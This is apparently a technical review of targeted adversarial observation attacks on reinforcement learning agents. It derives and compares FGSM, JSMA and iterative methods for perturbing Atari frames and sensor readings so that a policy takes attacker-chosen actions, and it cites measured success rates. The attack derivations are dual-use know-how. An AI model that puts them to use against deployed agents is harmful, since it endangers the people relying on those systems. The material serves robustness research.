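# Targeted Misclassification Attacks on the Observations of Reinforcement Learning Agents

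## What an observation attack on a learned policy is

A targeted misclassification attack adds a small perturbation to a classifier's input so that the classifier outputs a label the attacker chose in advance. The first examples came from image recognition. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, cite an early one in which faint changes to a picture of a vehicle led a neural network to label it an ostrich. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, proposed that the same methods would work on reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to play games, steer vehicles or control robots. Here the attacker chooses an action instead of a label, such as braking, turning left or moving a paddle up. In one of their examples, an attacker manipulates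 a drone's obstacle avoidance to make it collide with something.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets for an attack on a deep reinforcement learning system: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. An observation attack alters only the observations. It leaves the environment, such as a game or a road, unchanged but gives the agent slightly false information about it.

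### The agent and its policy

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. The agent picks an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a numerical reward. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) set up this loop with Atari 2600 games. The observation was the screen image and the reward was the change in score, which could come thousands of steps after the action that caused it. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its input to an action. The return is the total reward over one episode, such as one full game. In training, the agent usually maximises a discounted return, in which a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>*k*</sup>, with γ slightly below 1.

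One screen image is not enough to play from. A still frame of Pong shows the ball's position but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, not its velocity. Mnih and colleagues therefore stacked the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. In this report, an observation is the single frame that the environment delivers at one step, and the state is the stack that the policy network receives. (Many papers use "state" for the true condition of the environment, which the agent never receives in full.) An Atari agent's state is 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

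Mnih and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, or DQN, on these stacks. The network has one output for each legal action, and their games have between 4 and 18 legal actions. Each output estimates a Q-value, the discounted future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the same state always produces the same action. Other training algorithms produce a stochastic policy, in which the network outputs a probability for each action and the agent samples its action from those probabilities.

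Compare this with a classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a classifier as a function *F* with one output per class, and its label for an input *x* as the class with the largest output:

$$C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i \qquad\qquad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

The right-hand formula is the DQN's policy. Both formulas take a long list of numbers, compute a short list of scores, and pick the largest score. An attacker who can work out how each input number changes each score has the same kind of information for attacking either one.

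A policy's outputs don't always correspond to a classifier's. A classifier's outputs normally pass through a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers adding up to 1, whereas Q-values are amounts of expected reward and can have any sum. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied a softmax to the Q-values when computing a perturbation, without changing how the victim chose its actions. A stochastic policy already outputs probabilities, but because it samples its actions, an attacker who raises the target action's probability to 0.9 still misses one step in ten on average. The comparison also requires a finite list of actions from which to pick the one with the largest output, and a robot whose action is a set of joint forces has no such list.

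### Any wrong action, or a chosen one

The agent under attack is called the victim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the perturbation makes the victim take any action other than the one it would have taken. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim takes the specific action the attacker chose, called the target action. Papernot and colleagues distinguish two kinds of targeted attack. In the first, the attacker creates a new input that the model assigns to the chosen class. In the second, which is harder, the attacker must change a specific existing input so that the model assigns it to the chosen class. An attacker of an agent nearly always faces the second task, because the game supplies the frame.

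Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful", since every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. The difference depends on the number of actions. With two actions there is none, but in an 18-action game an untargeted attacker can accept any of 17 actions, while a targeted attacker needs a specific one. Carlini and Wagner also report results for random, easiest and hardest target classes. Doing the same for policies would help, because an attacker with a plan needs particular actions at particular moments and cannot settle for whichever is easiest to induce. The crafting test in the 2017 paper counted successes in inducing "a random game action other than the current optimal", which is not the hardest case.

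### Two ways to write the attacker's problem

Write *s* for the victim's state, δ for the perturbation vector (one number to add to each input number) and *a*† for the target action. One version of the problem asks for the smallest perturbation that does the job:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a Q(s+\delta, a) = a^{\dagger}$$

This is the form in which Papernot and colleagues posed it for classifiers. The other version fixes a budget ε and asks for the best perturbation that stays inside it:

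$$\min_{\delta} \ell(s+\delta, a^{\dagger}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the target action gains on the others. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, set both forms side by side, in their untargeted versions, as the two usual definitions of an adversarial attack.

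Smallest-perturbation attacks and fixed-budget attacks need different measures of performance. A smallest-perturbation method continues until the policy chooses the target action, so its success rate may be close to perfect, and the informative result is the size of δ. A fixed-budget method keeps the perturbation within ε, so the informative result is its success rate. A 100% success rate for a smallest-perturbation method and a 60% rate for a fixed-budget method therefore do not show that the first method is better. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of fixed size, is a fixed-budget method. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few input numbers at a time until the output flips, is a smallest-perturbation method.

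Neither method solves its problem exactly. Papernot and colleagues point out that neural networks are non-linear and the search is not convex. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation. A failed attack therefore shows only that the method found no perturbation that works, and one may still exist within the same budget.

### How large is "small"

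The double bars in those formulas stand for a norm, which is a way of measuring the length of δ. Researchers use four norms, and Huang and colleagues scaled three of them so that one value of ε gives comparable limits. The table shows the limits under their scaling for an Atari state, which consists of 28,224 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), at ε = 0.001, a budget they tested.

| Norm | What it measures | Limit at ε = 0.001 |
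|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | the largest change to any single number | 0.001 |
| L2 | the Euclidean length of the whole vector | 0.168 |
| L1 | the sum of all changes, ignoring sign | 28.2 |
| L0 | how many numbers change at all | no equivalent |

The L-infinity limit lets the attacker shift all 28,224 numbers, each by a thousandth of the range. The L1 limit also lets the attacker turn just 28 numbers from black to white. The L0 limit caps how many numbers change, but not how far each one moves.

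A shift of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image. Rounding to 8 bits would erase it, so the attack works only if the attacker changes the pixel values after any such rounding. Scales also differ between papers. *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) measures pixels from 0 to 255, so an ε of 1 in that paper is about 0.004 in the table.

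### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the victim's weights and can compute gradients through them, while a black-box attacker lacks the weights. Papernot and colleagues list finer levels of access for attacks on classifiers, from most to least: the network plus its training data, the network alone, similar training data without the network, the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs, and a collection of past inputs and outputs.

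The levels of attacker knowledge are a little different for agents, because an agent generates its own training data by playing. Huang and colleagues consider two black-box attackers. The weaker one has only the training environment and does not know which algorithm trained the victim. The stronger one also knows the algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture, and lacks only the random starting weights. Behzadan and Munir assume an attacker who knows the format of the victim's input and its reward function, but not its weights or exact architecture. This attacker can change any pixel of the game, within a limit ε at each step, but cannot change the score. An attacker without the weights usually trains a replica, computes perturbations on it and hopes they also work on the victim. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines black-box access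 in this way, and gives the example of using a DQN as a stand-in for a victim trained by a different algorithm.

### The 2017 proposal

Behzadan and Munir start from an adversarial policy, a rule that gives the action the attacker wants in every state. At each step the attacker looks up that action and computes a perturbation vector that gives it the highest Q-value. They write that this is "procedurally similar to targeted misclassification attacks", in which the attacker seeks a minimal perturbation that gives an incorrect target class the highest likelihood. They conclude that methods developed for classifiers, such as FGSM and JSMA, can supply the vector. They used the idea to attack an agent still in training, but their argument applies equally to a trained policy.

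They expect DQNs to be vulnerable because a DQN, like a classifier, is trained by gradient descent on a loss. A stronger reason is that the two have the same form once trained, since each is a differentiable function that outputs one score per option. Any attack method that needs only such a function will therefore run on a DQN policy. This similarity does not guarantee that the method will find a small enough perturbation, or that the resulting actions will accomplish anything for the attacker.

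### Where the likeness to image classification ends

As Hussenot and colleagues point out, a frame of Pong has no correct label, unlike a photograph of a cat. Huang and colleagues therefore had to treat the victim's preferred action as the right one, assuming that the victim plays well. If it plays poorly, an untargeted attack could improve its play by chance. Because there are no labels, a targeted attack also requires a person or program to choose which action the attacker should want at each step, a task that attackers of image classifiers never had.

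An agent's wrong move also changes what it observes afterwards, whereas misclassifying one photograph has no effect on the next. Schott and colleagues explain that a perturbed observation does not alter the environment, and affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. If it does, the agent may reach situations that neither its training nor the attacker's planning covered.

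Success must also be measured over the whole episode. Huang and colleagues measured harm as the drop in the victim's return, averaged over ten games. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker also tries to minimise the victim's expected total reward, as does the attacker in *CIVA* (2026), a paper on newer visual agents, under an L-infinity limit on every step. But a low return is a poor measure of control, because a victim can lose badly without ever taking the actions the attacker wanted. A targeted attack therefore needs a second measure, such as the share of steps on which the victim took the target action.

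Finally, the attacker has to change each frame after the environment produces it and before the agent receives it. Behzadan and Munir suggest predicting the frame, being faster than the agent's sampling rate, or causing a delay. Their version of Pong delivered 8 frames a second, which leaves 125 milliseconds for each. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) gives a shorter limit of 7.9 milliseconds per step for a simulated two-legged walker. FGSM needed about 0.3 milliseconds, well within that limit, but another published attack, OSFW, took 20 milliseconds, which was too long.

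### Perturbing one observation or the whole stack

The victim's network takes four frames as input, three of which arrived at earlier steps and are now stored in the agent's memory. The obvious way to run FGSM is to compute the gradient for all 28,224 numbers in the input and perturb them all. Hussenot and colleagues object that this kind of attack "actually means manipulating the memory of the agent". An attacker who intercepts frames between the screen and the agent cannot do this, because they can alter each frame only once, as it passes.

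Frame stacking also puts every frame in four successive states, so an attack on the whole stack can perturb the same frame up to four times. If the program stores each altered frame and alters it again at the next step, the changes to a single pixel can add up to 4ε when the reported budget is ε. Hussenot and colleagues note that, depending on the implementation, this can break the bound most authors assume.

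Their own attack perturbs only the newest frame, so it can change 7,056 numbers instead of 28,224, and it treats the three older frames as already perturbed. With stacked frames, the rule that a perturbation matters only if it changes the decision at its own step doesn't fully hold, because a perturbation that fails at first stays in the victim's input for three more steps and can still change a later decision. Behzadan and Munir's 2017 experiments altered pixels in all four frames of a state, and Huang and colleagues also attacked the network's full input, so both gave the attacker more control than a person tampering with a camera would have.

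Whether the 2017 proposal works therefore depends on several questions. Can FGSM, JSMA or a stronger method find, at a single step, a small perturbation that makes the victim choose the target action? If it can, where do the target actions come from, and do they lead the victim where the attacker wants over hundreds of steps? Does any of this still work when the attacker cannot access the weights, has only a few milliseconds per frame, and has access to only the newest observation?

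## The one-step gradient attack (FGSM)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes a single gradient, the rate at which a loss changes with each input number, and then moves every input number up or down by the same small amount ε, according to the gradient's sign. For an image classifier, the attacker can use the training loss. A DQN's training loss measures how well its Q-values predict future reward and does not depend on which action has the highest Q-value, so the attacker has to construct a different loss.

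### A loss for a chosen action

Changing one pixel slightly shifts all of a DQN's Q-values a little, but the highest nearly always stays the highest, so the agent takes the same action. The action changes only at boundaries in the input space where two Q-values tie for highest. Its gradient with respect to the input is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to decide which way to change the input.

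This is why Huang and colleagues computed their perturbations through a softmax of the Q-values, which changes smoothly:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{Q_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q_b/T}}$$

Here *Q<sub>a</sub>* is short for *Q*(*s*, *a*), and *T* is a positive number, the temperature, which they set to 1. Write *t* for the target action (*a*† in the earlier formulas). The loss for *t* is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and a distribution that puts all its weight on *t*, which comes down to minus the logarithm of *p<sub>t</sub>*:

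$$J_t(s) = -\log p_t = \log \sum_b e^{Q_b/T} - \frac{Q_t}{T}$$

The loss is close to zero when the target has nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as the target's probability approaches zero. Its gradient with respect to the state is

$$\nabla J_t = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\sum_a p_a \nabla Q_a - \nabla Q_t\Big)$$

For an Atari state, each ∇*Q<sub>a</sub>* contains 28,224 numbers, but the attacker does not have to compute these gradients separately, because one backward pass through the network gives the whole expression. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the part in brackets equals the sum of *p<sub>a</sub>*(∇*Q<sub>a</sub>* − ∇*Q<sub>t</sub>*) over all the other actions. Moving the input against this gradient raises the target's Q-value relative to the average of the other actions' Q-values, weighted by their softmax probabilities.

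The temperature affects FGSM through the weights. The factor 1/*T* in front has no effect, because FGSM ignores the gradient's overall size. Suppose a game has six actions, and the victim's preferred action has a Q-value 0.1 above the other five, which tie. At *T* = 1 the preferred action gets a weight of 0.18 and each of the others 0.16, so the gradient gives little extra weight to the action that the attacker has to beat. At *T* = 0.1 the preferred action's weight is 0.35. At *T* = 0.01 it is above 0.999, and the gradient depends almost entirely on the preferred action and the target.

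Gaps that small do occur. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), a paper on training agents to resist attacks, criticises an earlier method for requiring a gap of 1 between Q-values, which can cause problems when the natural gap is smaller. A temperature of 1 suits a stochastic policy, because its network was trained to produce probabilities this way. For a DQN it is arbitrary, and the right value depends on the scale of the game's rewards.

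A low temperature can also cause numerical errors, because the exponentials in the softmax quickly become too large or too small for a computer to represent. Hussenot and colleagues advise a temperature low enough for the softmax to resemble the agent's real choice but not so low that it causes these errors, and they used 0.1 when computing fixed masks. The untargeted attack suffers more at low temperatures because its loss depends on the probability of the action the victim already prefers. That probability is almost exactly 1, so the gradient nearly vanishes, and rounding can turn it into zeros again. The targeted loss keeps a large gradient as long as the victim prefers an action other than the target.

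### From a linear approximation to a single step

Write *g* for the gradient ∇*J<sub>t</sub>*. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

$$J_t(s+\delta) \approx J_t(s) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i$$

The attacker wants this as low as possible while keeping every δ<sub>*i*</sub> between −ε and ε. Each term of the sum involves only one input number, so the attacker can treat the terms one at a time, and each is lowest when δ<sub>*i*</sub> has size ε and the opposite sign to *g<sub>i</sub>*. The result is targeted FGSM. The untargeted version starts from the loss for the victim's preferred action, *a*\*, and goes up instead of down:

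$$\delta_{\text{targeted}} = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J_t) \qquad\qquad \delta_{\text{untargeted}} = +\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J_{a^*})$$

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives both the targeted and untargeted forms for image classifiers, with the same change of sign. The two formulas produce the same perturbation when there are only two actions, but they differ when there are more. The untargeted perturbation raises a mixture of all the other actions relative to *a*\*, and any of them may end up ranked highest.

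According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such tiny changes affect the output because they add up across many inputs. If a linear function has *n* inputs and its weights have an average size of *m*, the perturbation changes the output by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. For an Atari state at ε = 0.001, ε*n* is about 28. Random noise of the same size pushes the output up about as often as down, so its typical effect grows only with the square root of *n*, and the corresponding figure is about 0.17. In their untargeted tests, Hussenot and colleagues found noise much less damaging than gradient attacks with the same limit.

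The same arithmetic suggests that agents with few inputs are harder to attack at a given ε. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, uses a lunar-landing task in which the agent receives 8 numbers and a driving task in which it receives 25. We can infer little about the agents in these tasks from a budget that defeats an Atari agent.

Many neural networks are nearly linear over short distances. Huang and colleagues note that deep networks often learn piecewise linear functions "with surprisingly large pieces". The linear prediction for the Q-values is exact if the original and perturbed states lie on the same piece. If the step crosses into another piece, the gradient at the original state may no longer give the right direction.

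### Three norms

Huang and colleagues derived a version of the step for each of three norms. The table gives the targeted forms, where *d* is the number of inputs and *g* is the gradient of the target's loss.

| Limit on δ | Perturbation | Predicted fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity norm at most ε | $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$ |
| L2 norm at most ε√*d* | $-\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\; g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\lVert g \rVert_2$ |
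| L1 norm at most ε*d* | push the inputs with the largest gradients to black or white until the budget runs out | at most $\varepsilon d\, \lVert g \rVert_\infty$ |

The L2 version changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so pixels that hardly matter change very little, whereas the L-infinity version changes every pixel by the same amount.

At the same ε, the L-infinity limit is the strictest and the L1 limit the loosest, because any perturbation that meets the L-infinity limit also meets the L2 limit, and any that meets the L2 limit also meets the L1 limit. One should therefore expect L1 attacks to do the most damage at equal ε, whatever the game.

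Pixel values must also stay within a valid range, so Hussenot and colleagues clip every attacked frame to between 0 and 255. If the formula would darken a pixel that is already black, clipping leaves the pixel unchanged and the attacker loses its contribution. The real effect on the loss can therefore be smaller than predicted.

### How large a budget the target needs

With two actions, the linear approximation also gives an estimate of the budget. Let *a* be the action the victim prefers and *t* the target. After the perturbation, the gap between them is about

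$$Q_a(s+\delta) - Q_t(s+\delta) \approx (Q_a - Q_t) - \delta\cdot\nabla(Q_t - Q_a)$$

FGSM sets δ to ε times the sign of ∇(*Q<sub>t</sub>* − *Q<sub>a</sub>*). Multiplying each number in a list by its own sign and adding up the results gives the sum of their absolute values, which is the L1 norm. The gap therefore shrinks by ε times that norm and closes at

$$\varepsilon^* \approx \frac{Q_a - Q_t}{\lVert \nabla (Q_t - Q_a) \rVert_1}$$

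In an invented example, the gap is 0.1 and the entries of the gradient have an average size of 0.01. The norm is then about 282, and the attacker needs an ε of about 0.00035, roughly a third of the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues tested. An attacker who can change only the newest frame controls a quarter of the inputs. If the gradient is spread evenly over the four frames, the norm falls to about 71 and the required ε rises to about 0.0014.

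The estimate depends on the ratio of the gap to the gradient, so a small gap does not by itself make a victim easy to attack. Multiplying every Q-value by ten does not change the estimate, because the gap and the gradient both grow tenfold.

The estimate is exact in the simplest case, a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. That budget is very large for an Atari attack, but these images were almost purely black and white, and people could still read the perturbed digits.

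### How a third action can spoil it

Most games have more than two actions. A perturbation that raises the target above the victim's preferred action also changes every other Q-value, and one of the others may rise faster. In Space Invaders, for example, the agent can move right, or move right and fire. The two actions are useful in similar situations, so a change to the picture that favours one probably favours the other too. The attacker needs the target to beat every other action *b*:

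$$\delta\cdot\nabla(Q_t - Q_b) > Q_b - Q_t \quad \text{for every } b \neq t$$

Each of these conditions has its own best perturbation, and a single δ is rarely best for all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues observed the same of classifiers with many classes, where one perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class at once.

This explains why targeted attacks need larger budgets. In the linear approximation, an untargeted attacker can choose the rival of *a*\* with the smallest two-action estimate. A targeted attacker has to raise *t* above every other action, so the budget must be at least the largest of the two-action estimates for *t*, and even that may not be enough.

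A bigger step will not necessarily help, because if a third action's score is rising faster than the target's, it gains more on the target as the step grows. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) describes an extreme case with handwritten digits, where targeted FGSM failed to turn a 1 into a 0 even with a perturbation of 0.4, and repeating small steps also failed on all 1,135 images of a 1. Gradient steps may be unable to reach some targets from a given starting point.

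Kurakin and colleagues found that a larger step helped little on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They took one step towards the class that the network considered least likely. With pixels from 0 to 255, a step of 2 cut the network's accuracy from 78.4% to 30.8%, and a step of 16 cut it only to 29.5%. Taking many small steps, with a total change of at most 16 per pixel, cut it to 0.7%. Accuracy falls equally for any wrong class, so these figures don't measure how often the attack reached its target.

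### Returns under untargeted FGSM

Huang and colleagues ran their white-box tests on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN and with two algorithms that produce stochastic policies, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). For each game and algorithm they trained five policies from different random starting weights, then attacked up to three whose scores in the last training iterations came within 80% of the best. Some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, left only one policy to attack.

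In many cases an L-infinity attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. DQN policies were more vulnerable than the others, most clearly to L-infinity attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Only the DQN attack relied on a makeshift softmax at an arbitrary temperature, but this substitution evidently did not severely weaken the attack, at least in its untargeted form. The experiment tested few policies per training algorithm, so it is weak evidence about which algorithm is safer.

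The L1 attacks lowered returns the most at a given ε, as expected from the nesting of the three limits. In one Pong frame, the L1 attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the DQN agent missed the real ball and lost the point. The loss does not refer to balls, but the pixels with the most influence on the agent's choice were evidently those where a ball might be, so an attack changing only a few pixels made a spot there. A person watching the screen could notice the spot, unlike the L-infinity perturbations.

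More recent figures for Pong are even lower. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports that white-box FGSM reduced the average score to between −19.6 and −20.5, where −21 is the worst possible, for victims trained with four algorithms, including DQN, TRPO and A3C. The scores barely differ between algorithms, but an attack that makes every victim lose nearly every point would hide any difference.

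None of these attacks was targeted. Huang and colleagues used the loss for the victim's preferred action to push the victim away from it, without choosing a replacement. Later tools use the method in the same way. *Gimitest* (2026), a program for testing learned policies, describes it as a way to undermine the policy's performance, and all three gradient attacks in *RoAd-RL* increase the loss on the policy's current output.

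### A direct test with chosen actions

Hussenot and colleagues tested targeted FGSM in 2019. The victim was a trained DQN, and the target actions came from a second agent, Rainbow, a later algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN and generally plays better. At each step, the attacker looked up the action Rainbow would take and perturbed the newest frame to make the DQN take it. The loss was the cross-entropy *J<sub>t</sub>* above, with a plain softmax. They compared FGSM with two kinds of iterative attack, which take several smaller steps, and tried each attack under L-infinity and L2 limits. The victims played Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, with results averaged over five trained copies of the agent.

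The authors call this attack "helpful" because a DQN that follows Rainbow's choices should score more than it would alone. Random disruption is very unlikely to make an agent play better, so a score close to Rainbow's is good evidence that the DQN was taking the actions the attacker chose.

The iterative attacks raised the DQN's score nearly to Rainbow's average in Space Invaders and HERO with an ε of about 1.5 on the 0–255 scale (0.006 on the 0–1 scale), and in Air Raid with an ε of 0.5. FGSM did not raise the score that far. The authors write that FGSM "is not enough" for targeted attacks because it can stop the victim from taking its preferred action but is not accurate enough to select a particular one. They also plotted each attacked game's return against the share of steps on which the victim took Rainbow's action. Returns were highest when more than 95% of the actions matched.

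The same paper found that an ε of 0.2 was generally enough for an untargeted attack to reduce a victim to the level of random play, and FGSM did well at this. The targeted attacks on Space Invaders and HERO used an ε roughly seven times as large. The comparison is rough because an attack can ruin an agent's play without causing a wrong action at every step, but to copy Rainbow it must cause the right one at nearly every step.

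The iterative attacks succeeded under the same limits, so suitable perturbations existed and FGSM failed to find them. Either interference from third actions or nonlinearity in the Q-function would produce this result. The softmax temperature may also have contributed. With a plain softmax and small gaps between Q-values, the gradient raises the target's Q-value relative to roughly the average of all the actions, but the attacker mainly needs to raise it above the highest one. Taking several steps lets the attacker correct the direction. The experiment varied the norm, the budget and the number of steps but not the temperature, so it cannot separate these causes.

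FGSM fell short even though its targets were probably relatively easy. Both agents had learned to play well, so on some steps the DQN would have taken Rainbow's action without any attack, and those steps count as matches. When the two disagreed, the DQN probably often still rated Rainbow's choice highly. The budget estimate above grows with the gap between the preferred action and the target, so forcing an action that the victim rates very low should usually require a larger budget.

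Hussenot and colleagues repeated the test on an untrained DQN with random weights, which was harder to steer. In Space Invaders, the attacked network reached a trained DQN's score at ε = 2.5 and Rainbow's score at ε = 5. In HERO, it needed ε = 5 and ε = 10 respectively, and in Air Raid it needed more than 3 to reach Rainbow's score. With a large enough ε, 90% of its actions matched Rainbow's. The network had no skill of its own, so its good play came entirely from the attacker's choice of actions. The result also means that a network with the right shape and enough inputs can be steered without being trained on rewards, though this takes a larger perturbation.

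In *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, a shorter account of the Space Invaders work, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin argue that, for each action available to the network, any state lies within a distance ε of a region where the network chooses that action, for budgets of the size they tested. Over 90% of actions matched in the untrained case, so "nearly any state" would be safer than "any state". The experiment also didn't test whether the attacker could have induced all the other actions at the same step, because Rainbow supplied only one target per step.

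### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The 2019 experiment is still the most direct evidence on one-step targeted attacks against a policy. Recent studies tend to leave FGSM out of targeted tests, or to use it and report only the damage. For example, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) attacks software that builds a map from camera images. It uses only an iterative attack in its targeted tests, on the prior judgement that a single gradient step is too weak, so it provides no new measurement of one-step targeted attacks.

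Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, come closest to a new test. The victim is a double DQN, a variant less prone to overestimating Q-values, that controls the voltage in a simulated electricity network with 123 connection points. The attacker alters only the voltage readings, and the target at each step is the action the agent rates worst, meaning the one with the lowest Q-value. They compare FGSM with PGD, an iterative attack, over 50 simulated days of 24 hourly decisions each.

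| | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per day | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Fall in the Q-value of the chosen action | – | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Share of altered readings at the maximum change | – | 92.1% | 43.9% |

FGSM reduced the reward more than PGD did, but PGD came nearer to the stated target of making the agent take its worst action. Chung and Zhang did not report how often the agent took that action. The fall in Q-value is a partial substitute, since it would be largest if the agent always took the lowest-valued action. FGSM lowered the Q-value half as much as PGD. The reward also includes penalties for switching equipment and for lost power, which may be why the attacks rank differently by reward than by number of voltage violations.

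The budget in this study was 0.1 for each voltage reading. If that is on the same scale as the voltages, where 1.0 is normal and the allowed range is 0.95 to 1.05, the attacker can make a normal voltage look like a serious fault in either direction. This distortion is much larger than those in the Atari experiments.

Chung and Zhang also print the FGSM formula with a plus sign, although they describe their loss as the discrepancy between the agent's policy and the worst-action target. As written, the formula would push the agent away from the target. This may be only a slip in the notation, but a sign error in the code could be hard to notice from the reward alone, because perturbing the readings in the wrong direction can also make the agent perform badly. Counting how often the agent took the target action would reveal such an error.

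Such counts do exist for iterative attacks on robot policies, and the rates can be low. *AttackVLA* (2025) used PGD to try to freeze robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. The attack succeeded 17.00% of the time on one model, 20.10% on another and 2.45% on a third. In *SEBA* (2025), PGD put one component of a simulated robot's action into a chosen range 37.2% of the time on a walking task and 46.2% on a reaching task. *SteerTrace* (2026), which covers robot policies that also predict future images, found that earlier attacks sometimes lowered the robot's success rate while barely moving its actions towards the chosen one.

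## The Jacobian saliency map attack and other few-pixel attacks

Papernot and colleagues designed the Jacobian saliency map attack as a targeted attack from the start. It changes only a few input values but normally pushes each one to the end of its range, whereas FGSM changes every value by a tiny amount.

### How one round works

Write *f<sub>a</sub>* for the network's output for action *a*, *s<sub>i</sub>* for the *i*-th input number and *t* for the target action. The attacker repeats four steps:

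1. Compute the Jacobian, a table that holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input number.
2. Give each input number a score for how far an increase would raise the target's output and lower the others.
3. Raise the best-scoring number to its maximum and remove it from the search.
4. Stop if the target now has the highest output, or if the number of changed inputs has reached a preset limit. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with the altered input.

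The scores together make up the saliency map. Each one depends on two quantities, the effect on the target and the summed effect on all the other actions:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial s_i} \qquad\qquad \beta_i = \sum_{a \neq t} \frac{\partial f_a}{\partial s_i}$$

$$S_i = \max(\alpha_i,\, 0) \times \max(-\beta_i,\, 0)$$

The score is positive only if increasing the input raises the target's output (α > 0) and lowers the total of the other outputs (β < 0).

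A second version of the map, with both conditions reversed, finds inputs to decrease.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs, adding the two α values and the two β values before applying the formula. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each scores zero alone, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6.

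On MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the attack turned digits into chosen other digits in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts. It could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, and successful attempts changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time. In a game such as Pong, where the screen is mostly black, an attacker who can only brighten pixels can add false objects but cannot erase the real ball.

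Some target digits were much harder to produce than others, and 1 and 7 were the hardest. When Papernot and colleagues tracked the probabilities during the attack, they found that the difficult cases needed more changes to leave the original class, but a similar number after that to reach the target. If policies behave in the same way, the number of changes an attack needs depends mostly on how strongly the victim favors its original action.

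### Probabilities make the score simpler

For a stochastic policy, or a DQN with an added softmax, the outputs are probabilities that sum to 1. If a pixel raises the target's probability by some amount, it must lower the other probabilities by the same amount in total. So β<sub>*i*</sub> = −α<sub>*i*</sub>, and the score becomes

$$S_i = \left(\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial s_i}\right)^2 \quad \text{where } \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial s_i} > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ elsewhere}$$

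The attack then picks the pixels that raise the target's probability fastest. It doesn't need to search over pairs, because the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest derivatives. The L1 version of FGSM ranks pixels in much the same way, but only once, whereas JSMA recomputes the ranking after every change.

### Raw Q-values can mislead it

Q-values have no fixed sum, so changing a pixel can raise all of them at once if it makes the whole position look better. If the change raises the target's Q-value by 0.05 and those of two other actions by 0.01 each, the target gains 0.04 on both. This is what the attacker wants, but β is positive, so the score is zero.

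How often this happens depends on the number of actions, *K*. Let *v* be the pixel's average effect on all the Q-values and *d* the extra effect on the target's. Then α = *v* + *d* and β = (*K* − 1)*v* − *d*, and the score is positive only if

$$-d < v < \frac{d}{K-1}$$

The average effect can be at most half of the target's extra gain with three actions, and at most a seventeenth with 18. Scoring pairs of pixels helps somewhat, because the second pixel can cancel the shared rise, but the attacker then has to change two pixels when one might have been enough.

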